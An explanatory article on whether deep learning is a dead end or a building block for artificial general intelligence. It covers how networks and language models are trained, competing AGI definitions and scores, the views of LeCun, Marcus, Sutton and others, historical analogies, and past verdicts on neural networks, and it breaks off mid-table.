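# Is deep learning a dead end or a building block for artificial general intelligence?

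## Deep learning, the current paradigm and general intelligence

Deep learning is a method of building computer programs by adjusting a many-layered network of simple arithmetic units, step by step, to fit examples. Almost all leading AI systems in 2026 depend on it, including the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do, or learn to do, the range of mental work a person can. Researchers have long disagreed about whether deep learning leads to AGI. Some call it a dead end, some call it a building block, and others think it is enough on its own. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "deep learning" and "AGI" to mean different things.

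### How a network learns

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of text, and passes them through its layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant, and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Without a nonlinear function, a hundred layers could compute no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. With one, later layers can build on earlier ones. In a network that recognises pictures, early layers may respond to edges, and later ones to arrangements of edges, then to noses and eyes. The network learns these features during training, without anyone programming them by hand.

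Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Suppose a toy network has one unit with a single weight w, and its output is max(0, w × x). If w is 0.5, the input x is 2 and the right answer is 3, the output is 1, which is 2 too low. With the squared difference as the loss, the loss is 4. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Here it is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, and the minus sign means that raising w lowers the loss. The training program multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. At a learning rate of 0.05, w goes from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.9. The output rises to 1.8 and the loss falls to 1.44. A second step takes w to 1.14 and the loss to about 0.52.

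Large networks have billions of weights or more. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute the gradient for all of them in one backward pass from output to input. The program then adjusts every weight slightly at the same time and repeats the process with new examples. The same procedure can be used for language, pictures or chess. The network's abilities depend on the data, the loss and how its units are connected.

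### How developers make a language model

Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017 in which the computation for each piece of text can draw on all the pieces before it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and train the network to predict the next one. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 2.30 if that probability was 0.1 and 0.69 if it was 0.5. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks this is an unusual task to train on, because doing it well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar.

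A pretrained network continues text, which is different from answering a question, so developers tune it on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second network learns to predict their choices. The pretrained network is then trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial, with rewarded actions made more likely. Here the actions are answers, and the reward is the second network's score.

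Reinforcement learning can also work without human opinion when a computer can check the result. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, or at a program that must pass certain tests. A checker marks each attempt, and gradient steps raise the probability of the sequences that passed. The model can therefore learn solutions that no person wrote down. But most work outside mathematics and programming has no automatic checker that is both reliable and inexpensive to run.

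Developers can also let the finished model compute for longer before it answers. The model writes out intermediate steps, and because each token takes another pass through the network, writing more steps uses more computation. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a setting for this. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, ran the model at each level. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the score on the foundation's standard set-up rises from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. However, the model scored 35.2% with the reasoning setting at "none", about twice its result at "low". OpenAI describes Astra as the product of years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend), so it comes from the same general approach.

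After training, developers fix the model's weights and release it. What a user tells the model becomes part of the text it is processing but does not change the network. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, call such models "frozen". *'It's missing something'* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who listed the ability to "continuously learn" after launch among the important things missing from GPT-5, the company's 2025 model.

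### What "the current paradigm" covers

In 2026, "the current paradigm" usually means the whole recipe above: large transformers, pretrained on human data, then trained by reinforcement learning and given computing time to reason. But people also use both this phrase and "deep learning" in much wider or narrower senses. The table lists these meanings from widest to narrowest, and each one includes the next.

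| Meaning | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | Every many-layered network that learns by gradient steps, whether for images, speech, games or text | Hand-written rules, logic programs, classical search |
| Transformers | One network design, in use for text, images, sound and molecules | Other designs, such as convolutional and recurrent networks |
| Large language models | Transformers pretrained to predict text, with or without later reinforcement learning and reasoning time | Transformers that learn other tasks from other data |
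| Pure scaling of language models | More parameters, data and computation with the same pretraining method | Any new training stage, objective or form of memory |

A limit on everything in one row also applies to the rows below it, but not necessarily to the rows above. A proof that no network trained by gradient descent could acquire some ability necessary for general intelligence would also rule out language models. If pretraining on more text stopped helping, reinforcement learning on checked answers might still work, and if language models as a whole stopped improving, a network trained on video might continue to improve. Success in one row also counts as success for the rows above it. A language model that reached general intelligence would show that deep learning can produce it, though not necessarily that scaling alone is enough.

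In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues built a deep network that read handwritten postcodes, and he has based his career on deep learning since. Khoja and Hiscott note that he is also among the researchers who argue that an intuitive grasp of how the physical world behaves may require more fundamental advances than today's models offer. These positions are consistent because his doubts concern the lower rows of the table.

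### Three kinds of definition

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a little-noticed paper on military technology. A few years later, a group of researchers wanted a name for the field's original ambition, because "artificial intelligence" had come to include things like spam filters. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same term, apparently without knowing that Gubrud had used it (Huxiu, *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识*, 2026). The term spread, but there is still no generally accepted test for AGI, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

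The most common approach to defining AGI is to require human-level performance over a broad range of tasks, but that level depends on which humans are used for comparison. Researchers at DeepMind compare systems with people skilled at each task. Todd defends this choice in *Do we already have AGI?*, arguing that employers do not fill most jobs with randomly selected people. On DeepMind's scale, a system is "competent AGI" when it beats the 50th percentile of skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert AGI" when it beats the 90th. The 2025 update of DeepMind's paper still rated existing systems as "emerging", one level below competent.

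In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account what the system started with, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. He rejects performance as the measure because, with enough built-in knowledge or practice data, a system can excel at any given task and still be helpless at the next. By his definition, if two systems are equally skilled, the one that needed less built-in knowledge and experience is more intelligent. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does.

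Both approaches have problems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares the main families of definition, warns that performance-based ones can be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them. Chollet's definition may be too narrow if, in practice, the test measures only skill at one class of abstract puzzle.

Economic definitions are based on work instead. *‘It’s missing something’* paraphrases OpenAI's definition as a highly autonomous system able to do a human's job. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also used a cruder definition, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object to the profit criterion in *A Definition of AGI* because the iPhone earns billions and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent. Their paper is also the most detailed attempt so far to quantify the breadth definition.

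### Scoring GPT-4 and GPT-5

That paper's 33 authors include both prominent critics of current methods, such as Gary Marcus, and a pioneer of deep learning, Yoshua Bengio. They define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide these abilities into ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests.

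| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled in two years, with the biggest gains in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. The long-term memory scores did not change. Retrieval stayed at 4 because both models recall facts fluently but also invent them, and storage stayed at zero. The storage questions cover things people remember easily, such as the name of somebody they met yesterday, the ending of a draft they read last night, or a format the office agreed on this week. Developers compensate by feeding in very long texts or attaching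 a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

The percentages deserve some caution. Human graders judge whether a system can do the tasks the paper specifies, so two graders may disagree. The paper leaves out physical skills, and its examples are all in English. The equal weights are also a choice. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) points out that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage would earn nine points towards AGI, and doubts that anything unable to retain new information deserves to be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this, noting that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia.

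How much the arithmetic matters is clear from *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which reworks the same results with a geometric mean. That kind of average multiplies scores together, so one very low score drags down the rest. For working memory GPT-5 has 100 on text, 0 on sound, 25 on vision and 50 on tasks that mix them. The ordinary average is 43.8 and the geometric mean 1.9. (Strictly it should be zero, so a tiny number evidently stands in for the missing score.)

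Khoja and Hiscott, one of whom helped write the definition, sort the advances that might close the gap into ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and paradigm shifts on the scale of pretrained transformers. They expect ordinary engineering to deal with nearly everything except memory storage, which they expect to take a standard breakthrough. Khoja puts the chance of a public model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. These are one author's estimates, and there are no later scores to test them against. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

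### One system, different verdicts

In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced that AGI had arrived, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as separate scales, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. GPT-4, a 2023 model, qualifies as AGI on that view, but is about a quarter of the way there by Hendrycks and colleagues' later measure.

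The same argument recurred with the release of Astra, a far stronger system. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", but when asked whether this was a formal announcement, he said AGI had become more of a spiritual concept, according to Huxiu. By contrast, the consultancy Forrester declares in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra meets the first of four stages. Forrester's definition, published in August 2025, required software to learn new skills, collaborate and build its own tools, but the first stage is a low bar because it allows for close human supervision within a specific domain.

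The evidence that Astra learns efficiently is strong but narrow. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's newest puzzle games, using the set-up that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize is still "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of what people have to learn. The economic case for calling Astra AGI is weaker. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) finds no public evidence that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI's own figures, listed by the AGI Society, include a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench.

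Astra has no published score on the ten-domain definition, but Forrester observes that what the model learns "dies with the run". If graders treated that as they treated GPT-5's memory, Astra would score zero for memory storage and at most 90% overall.

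## What "dead end" and "building block" each claim

Someone who calls deep learning a dead end could mean that it has stopped improving, that it will level off before it reaches general intelligence, or that whatever reaches general intelligence will use little of it. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. "Building block" can mean either a part of the eventual system or a tool that helps people find that system.

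| Claim | Meaning | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | The method has stopped producing progress | Several generations use more computation and gain nothing on new tests | A clear gain on new tests from the same method |
| Capped | Progress continues but will level off below AGI | A proof, or failure at every scale, on an ability that AGI requires | The method reaches AGI with nothing added |
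| Detour | Whatever reaches AGI will reuse little of the method | A rival that shares little with the method overtakes it on most tasks | A general system has the method at its core |
| Component | A general system would contain the method alongside other parts | A combined system does far more than the method alone, and fails without it | A general system does not contain it |
| Research tool | The method helps people, or other systems, find its successor | The successor's inventors relied on it for ideas, code or experiments | Inventors find the successor just as soon without it |

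### How the claims fit together

A condition is sufficient for a result if it guarantees the result, and necessary if the result cannot happen without it. Flour is necessary for a wheat loaf but not sufficient, since the baker also needs water. Calling a method capped means that it is not sufficient for AGI, but leaves open whether it is necessary. In ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, an interview from when GPT-3 was a leading model, LeCun called large language models and similar research "necessary but not sufficient", then said more cautiously that they "may be a component" of a future intelligent system. The second statement is weaker because a component may not be necessary, as with the wood in early aeroplanes, which later ones flew without.

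A method can also be capped without having stalled. Suppose its score on some test goes from 40 to 60, 70, 75 and 77.5, closing half the remaining distance to 80 each time. The score improves with every generation but never reaches 80, so if general intelligence requires 90, the method is capped. A stall below AGI shows that a method is capped only if the stall is permanent, since a method that stops improving for two years may start again.

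A claim that a method has stalled is therefore much easier to refute than a claim that it is capped. One good new model can refute the first, but only AGI itself would settle the second. Someone who believes in a cap can accept any progress unless they have said in advance which ability will stay out of reach. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, had to separate the two claims in November 2025. After an interview in which he seemed to announce the end of scaling, he explained that current methods would keep improving without stalling but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder (2025).

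Most people who call something a detour also think it is capped, but neither claim implies the other. Language models might be able to reach AGI by 2045 and still be a detour because a system of another design got there in 2035. A capped method can also supply half of the system that succeeds. Whether language models can be such a component is the main point of dispute in *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel's interview with one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Patel suggested that language models could be the base on which later systems learn from experience. Sutton answered that researchers can always begin with human knowledge, but in practice this has always turned out badly because they become locked into it. He expects systems that learn from experience to supersede language models, whether or not those models have any fixed limit.

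"Detour" and "component" contradict each other when applied to the same method, but the border between them is vague. 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI* describes a three-layer design that LeCun proposed in 2026. A language model handles language, code and mathematics. A world model, which is an internal representation that predicts what actions would do, handles planning, and a third layer holds the goals and safety limits. The language model is a component of this design, but it would also be fair to call it a detour if nearly all of the system's generality came from the other two layers and engineers could replace it with something simpler. One could test this by removing the language model and measuring what the remaining system can do.

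A research tool can be any of the other things, even stalled, because a tool can be useful without improving. In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, points out that scaling need not solve continual learning (learning that lasts and continues during use) by itself, because a scaled-up model "might invent a way" to solve it. He thinks this is unlikely to happen soon. If a language model invented its successor with no human help, many people would say that it had already been generally intelligent, and so had never been capped. It is easier to argue that a capped model could lead to its successor if people do some of the work, or if inventing the successor takes a narrower set of abilities than AGI does.

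### Airships and vacuum tubes

Older technologies show what people could and could not have known while different approaches were still competing. In the first few decades of the twentieth century, airships and aeroplanes were rivals for long-distance travel. An airship floats because its gas is lighter than the air it displaces, and each cubic metre of hydrogen lifts about 1.1 kilograms. A bigger airship could therefore carry more, and carry it further. The *Graf Zeppelin* flew round the world in 1929. The *Hindenburg*, which entered service in 1936, held about 200,000 cubic metres of gas, enough to lift some 220 tonnes, including the ship's own weight.

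Airships were still improving, but their speed was limited. The power needed to push an object through the air rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Doubling the *Hindenburg*'s top speed of about 135 km/h would have taken around eight times the engine power, and the heavier engines and extra fuel would have used up much of the lift.

Aeroplane builders took their wings and controls from gliders and had no use for the airship's gas cells, enormous hull or giant sheds. Some things did carry over. Both industries used light petrol engines and duralumin, a strong aluminium alloy, and the designer Claude Dornier worked on metal structures for the Zeppelin company before he became known for his metal aeroplanes. For fast passenger travel, the airship design was a detour, though the aeroplane gained a little from the work on it.

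Someone comparing range and passenger numbers in 1929 would have chosen the airship, because no airline flew paying passengers across the Atlantic by aeroplane until Pan American started in 1939. An engineer who calculated the power needed for higher speeds would have had good reason to doubt the airship much earlier, even without knowing how well aeroplanes would turn out.

The vacuum tube is a less clear case. A tube controls a current of electrons inside an airless glass bulb. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 of them. Tubes used a lot of power, ran hot and burned out. In December 1947, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain at Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor, which did the same job in a small piece of germanium. Tube computers kept improving during the 1950s, so the tube had not stalled either, but its heat and size limited how small and cheap a computer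 could become.

Engineers got rid of the bulb, the vacuum and the heated filament but kept binary logic, stored programs and many circuit designs, including the flip-flop, a two-state circuit from 1918. IBM's 7090, first delivered in 1959, was a transistor version of the tube-based 709 and could run the 709's programs. The tube was thus a detour for computing, but the electronic digital computer, which was first built with tubes, was not. Tubes were also a research tool, because the electronic instruments of the 1940s, including those at Bell Labs, depended on them.

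Bell Labs knew enough about the faults of vacuum tubes to set up a group in 1945 to look for a replacement in solid materials. It did not know which design would work, and the first one from William Shockley, one of the group's leaders, failed.

In both cases, people who understood how the device worked could find good reasons to expect a limit before its successor had replaced it. It was much harder to foresee what the successor would reuse. Calling language models a detour is likewise a prediction about a system that nobody has built. These two cases don't show how often such critics are right, because the successor won in both. Such predictions can be premature, as when engineers predicted the end of chip miniaturisation many times before it slowed.

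### Who says what, and about which method

The best-known use of "dead end" comes from coverage of LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company that develops world models. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) uses the phrase "essentially a dead end" to paraphrase his view of language models. DT Next's *An AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’ is marching*, a reprint of a New York Times article, quotes him as saying that they are "not a path" to human-level intelligence. He does not think they have stalled. In The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he says they are becoming "really good at generating code" and will probably be useful in more and more applications.

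LeCun's alternative to language models is also deep learning. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes training a neural network to turn an observation into an abstract summary while also training a predictor that works on those summaries. He thinks the field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" to reach advanced machine intelligence. He therefore sees a limit to what language models can achieve but keeps deep learning as a component.

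But the approach he rejects varies. In 2025 he ruled out reaching human-level AI by "just scaling up LLMs", according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, which leaves room for language models with something added. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports his claim about training on text alone, which would not apply to models that also learn from pictures and sound. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he said in July 2026 that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world". That statement also covers video generators, which are not language models. If a model trained to generate both text and video reached AGI, it would refute the statement about generative models but not the one about text alone.

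Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the field, argued more narrowly in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI. Astra's results show that the current paradigm as a whole has not stalled, but they do not refute Marcus, because OpenAI also used reinforcement learning and extra computing time for reasoning. He had already described reasoning time in the article as a new thing to scale, which would help for a while but probably not be enough.

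Chollet's complaint doesn't exactly fit any of the five claims. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reprints his remark that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He is describing a delay, and a method can delay AGI by drawing people away from other work but still be part of the system that achieves it.

The heads of the leading laboratories mostly talk about when AGI will arrive. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, says that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and LeCun both think language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. But the remarks he quotes from Hassabis are milder. Hassabis says that today's systems are "nowhere near" AGI and that "maybe" one or two more breakthroughs are necessary. The table lists each speaker's remarks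 and the date of the source.

| Speaker | Method in question | What the speaker said | Nearest claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Large language models | They are not a path to superintelligence or human-level intelligence | Capped | DT Next, January 2026 |
| Gary Marcus | Pure scaling | It has not worked, but "may be part of the solution" | Capped, perhaps a component | Marcus, February 2025 |
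| Richard Sutton | Large language models | They are "starting in the wrong place" | Detour | Patel, September 2025 |
| François Chollet | OpenAI's work on language models | It set AGI back by five to ten years | Delay, closest to detour | Afifi-Sabet, October 2026 (reprint) |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | Current scaling | It will keep improving, with something important missing | Capped | The Decoder, November 2025 |
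| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Existing techniques | They might scale to AGI "with some innovation" | Component, or nearly sufficient | Transformer, July 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI models, no method named | They will do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years | No cap in sight | Kahn, January 2026 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No method named | We are already starting to pass human-level AGI | No cap in sight | Kahn, January 2026 |

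Amodei and Altman could both be right even if scaling isn't sufficient, because their companies can change methods. The publication Transformer reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs.

Nobody in the table says that deep learning as a whole is a detour, and the new companies that Transformer describes are not based on that view either. Those working on world models or on reinforcement learning without human data still train large neural networks. Yuan Cao's Unreasonable Labs moves further from the current paradigm by adding explicit symbolic reasoning, but it would connect this to a language model.

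### How headlines widened the claim

Headlines can easily give a different impression. In March 2022, Marcus published an article called "Deep learning is hitting a wall". In the two paragraphs he later picked out as central, he discusses scaling and questions whether getting better at predicting words amounts to comprehension. The title is much broader than that argument because it covers all of deep learning. "Hitting a wall" could also mean either that a method has stalled or that there is a limit to what it can achieve. LeCun mocked the article at the time, writing that AI was not hitting a wall. Four years later, French Tech Journal's headline for his own talk used the phrase "hit a wall" about language models. These positions are compatible, because one is about AI in general and the other is about language models.

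Coverage of LeCun has broadened his views in the same way. ZDNET's headline says he dismisses "most of today's AI approaches", although in the interview he calls the main ones necessary. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry* (2026) reports his opinion that language models are a dead end for superintelligence, but its headline says that everything the industry knows about AI is wrong. NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026), his own university's short notice about the New York Times interview, extends his criticism to language models "and similar approaches". None of the three uses the words "deep learning" for what he rejects, but a reader who knows that nearly all of today's AI is built on deep learning could reasonably conclude that he has given up on it.

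## Earlier verdicts that neural networks were finished

Since the 1960s, researchers have several times given up on neural networks or urged others to, and networks have usually gone on to do much of what critics doubted they could do. But enthusiasts have a poor record of predictions too, about both networks and the rule-based programs that competed with them.

### The perceptron

In July 1958, the US Office of Naval Research announced that it was funding the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a learning machine. Rosenblatt demonstrated it in simulation on an IBM computer, where it correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of a field in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

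The demonstration involved much less than that. Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that the machine relied on which points of its artificial retina lit up, and could not recognise a square as the same shape in different places. Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but in 1959 he had himself credited the perceptron with "original ideas". He also told the press that later perceptrons would recognise people and translate speech. Neural networks now do both, about half a century later than his audience might have expected.

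The first perceptron built as hardware had a retina of 400 sensors, connected to 512 "association units", which were connected to eight output units. Each association unit received signals from at most 40 sensors. Training changed only the weights between the association units and the outputs, which is why people call it a single-layer machine. Rosenblatt claimed that if some setting of those weights would solve a task, his training procedure would find one in a finite number of steps. Marvin Minsky, a former schoolmate of Rosenblatt's who had given up on networks, didn't believe this at first, but it turned out to be correct. Minsky then began to ask which tasks no setting of the weights would solve.

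Minsky and most other leading AI researchers favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. In 1963, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, an influential collection of AI papers, because they found the progress "barely discernible". Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, their analysis of neural networks, in 1969.

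### Why one layer cannot compute exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two inputs is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single unit could compute it. The unit multiplies the inputs x and y by weights a and b, and outputs 1 if ax + by is greater than a threshold t. The four cases require the following:

- For inputs 0 and 0 the output must be 0, so t ≥ 0.
- For inputs 1 and 0 the output must be 1, so a > t.
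- For inputs 0 and 1 the output must be 1, so b > t.
- For inputs 1 and 1 the output must be 0, so a + b ≤ t.

If a and b are each greater than t, then a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t. This contradicts the last requirement, so no choice of weights works.

Adding one hidden unit, h, between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The unit detects when both inputs are 1 and then suppresses the output.

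| x | y | h (1 if x + y > 1.5) | x + y − 2h | Output (1 if this is above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An association unit that receives both inputs can serve as the hidden unit, so a real perceptron could compute exclusive-or for two points. Minsky and Papert's results concerned perceptrons in which each association unit receives input from only a small part of a large retina. They proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one unit receives input from the whole retina. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron can tell whether a figure is all in one piece only if some units receive input from many hundreds of points.

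One of their proofs uses a disconnected figure that becomes connected if one of its two ends is changed, but not if both are. If no association unit receives input from both ends, each change adds a fixed amount to the total reaching the output unit. To classify the figures correctly, that total must exceed the threshold after either change alone but not after both, which is impossible for the same reason as before.

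### From a theorem to a verdict

Network researchers already knew that hidden units would help, but they did not know how to train them, because an error at the output does not directly show which earlier weights caused it. Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to many layers would be "sterile". They had no proof that training hidden units was impossible, called for research to test their judgement, and allowed that someone might find a good learning theorem.

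David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure. He added that people, like perceptrons, cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. This is a reasonable defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but a weaker defence of it as a general-purpose machine, because a patient person can count the dots.

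By then few people were left to carry on the work. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved to antennas and signal processing. A group at the Stanford Research Institute lost its neural network funding in 1966 and built a robot based on symbolic AI instead. Rosenblatt continued his research until he died in a boating accident in 1971. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, the main military funder of AI, had chosen the symbolic approach, and he never obtained funding on the scale it provided.

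Many people nevertheless came to believe that *Perceptrons* had proved the whole approach worthless. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran attributes this to symbolic AI having established itself, with its own funding and figures of authority. His method rules out explaining the outcome by one side having the better case. But his interviews and documents also point to a technical cause. The groups at Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute were both struggling to train networks with several layers before they left the field.

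In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) agrees that *Perceptrons*, his book with Minsky, demonstrated "something much less" than people thought. He concedes that it wrongly suggested that one-layer networks were central to the approach, and that there was "some hostility" behind the work. He and Minsky had thought that money spent on network research was being wasted. But Papert was still unimpressed by the networks of the 1980s, one of which had taken 2,232 training cycles to learn exclusive-or.

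That network learned by backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had made widely known in 1986. Backpropagation solved the problem that the groups of the 1960s had failed to solve. The proof that the single-layer perceptron is limited still holds, but its successor added hidden layers and a way to train them, while keeping the weighted units and the idea of learning from errors.

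### The 1990s and ImageNet

Interest in neural networks declined again during the 1990s, this time without any famous proof. Networks with many layers were hard to train because the gradient tended to shrink as it passed backward through them. The S-shaped function that most researchers used in each unit has a slope of at most 0.25. Ignoring the weights, ten such layers shrink the gradient to about one millionth of its original size or less, so the early layers hardly learn.

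Many researchers turned to the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples with the widest possible margin. This was reasonable because support vector machines often did at least as well as neural networks on the small data sets of the time, and their training problem has a single best solution, whereas a network may settle on a poor one.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs had to identify the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per picture. All five of their network's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Their network had eight layers of adjustable weights, and they trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs in about a week, using two graphics cards made for video games.

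The network used backpropagation and a convolutional design, like LeCun's 1989 postcode reader. It also had newer parts, including a unit that passes positive sums on unchanged. For those sums the unit's slope is 1, so it does not shrink the gradient. A lack of data and computing power, along with a few design details, had caused much of the earlier difficulty with neural networks. The pessimists of the 1990s were right about the networks they could train at the time, but those difficulties were not permanent.

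In September 2017, Hinton told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and that his view was "throw it all away and start again". He doubted that the brain works this way, and thought that a good learner should not need people to label all its examples. Earlier that year, researchers at Google had published the transformer, which also learns by backpropagation. Language models built on it learn mostly from unlabelled text. Hinton may still be right about the brain, but backpropagation has continued to work in machines.

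### Marcus, Alexander and the failures of GPT

Gary Marcus's 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, raised doubts similar to those in his 2018 paper. He cited research in which larger language models made little progress on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also described a 2021 NetHack contest in which a symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one at a game that generates a new dungeon each time. He concluded that scaling might already be close to diminishing returns, and that AI should combine deep learning with symbolic methods. GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better at reasoning than the models he had discussed, though reports of a plateau returned in 2024.

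Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had meanwhile checked some of Marcus's earlier examples, in which Marcus gave language models the start of a story and let them continue it. GPT-2 added one trophy to two and got five. The first version of GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" in a story about someone who drinks cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it.

In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander gave the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. It answered between five and seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed correctly, depending on how strictly one marks them. He gave it 4.5 out of 6 on the prompts that the first GPT-3 had failed. He expected this pattern to continue, with critics finding new failures and the next model fixing them. But he said this pattern did not prove Marcus wrong, because programmers could correct every fault that people found in a simple chatbot without making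 it intelligent.

Marcus accepts in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) that the models had improved, but argues that only the specific failures had been fixed, while the types of problem, such as physical and social reasoning, remained. His co-author Ernest Davis also objected that Alexander had tested only questions the old model got wrong, so he could not see whether the new one had got worse at others. Davis ran the full set and found a smaller improvement, with worse answers to some questions.

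A forum post from 2023, *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs*, reports that GPT-4 answered all 15 prompts correctly. The prompts had been online for years, so GPT-4 could have seen them in training. It still did well when the author reworded a couple of them, which makes memorisation less likely, but two questions are a very small test. One commenter suggested a better test, arguing that if a type of problem will always be hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark on which they keep failing.

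The exchange also produced a list of predictions with probabilities, which is unusual in this debate. Alexander published five in June 2022, and Marcus answered them in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022).

| Prediction | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
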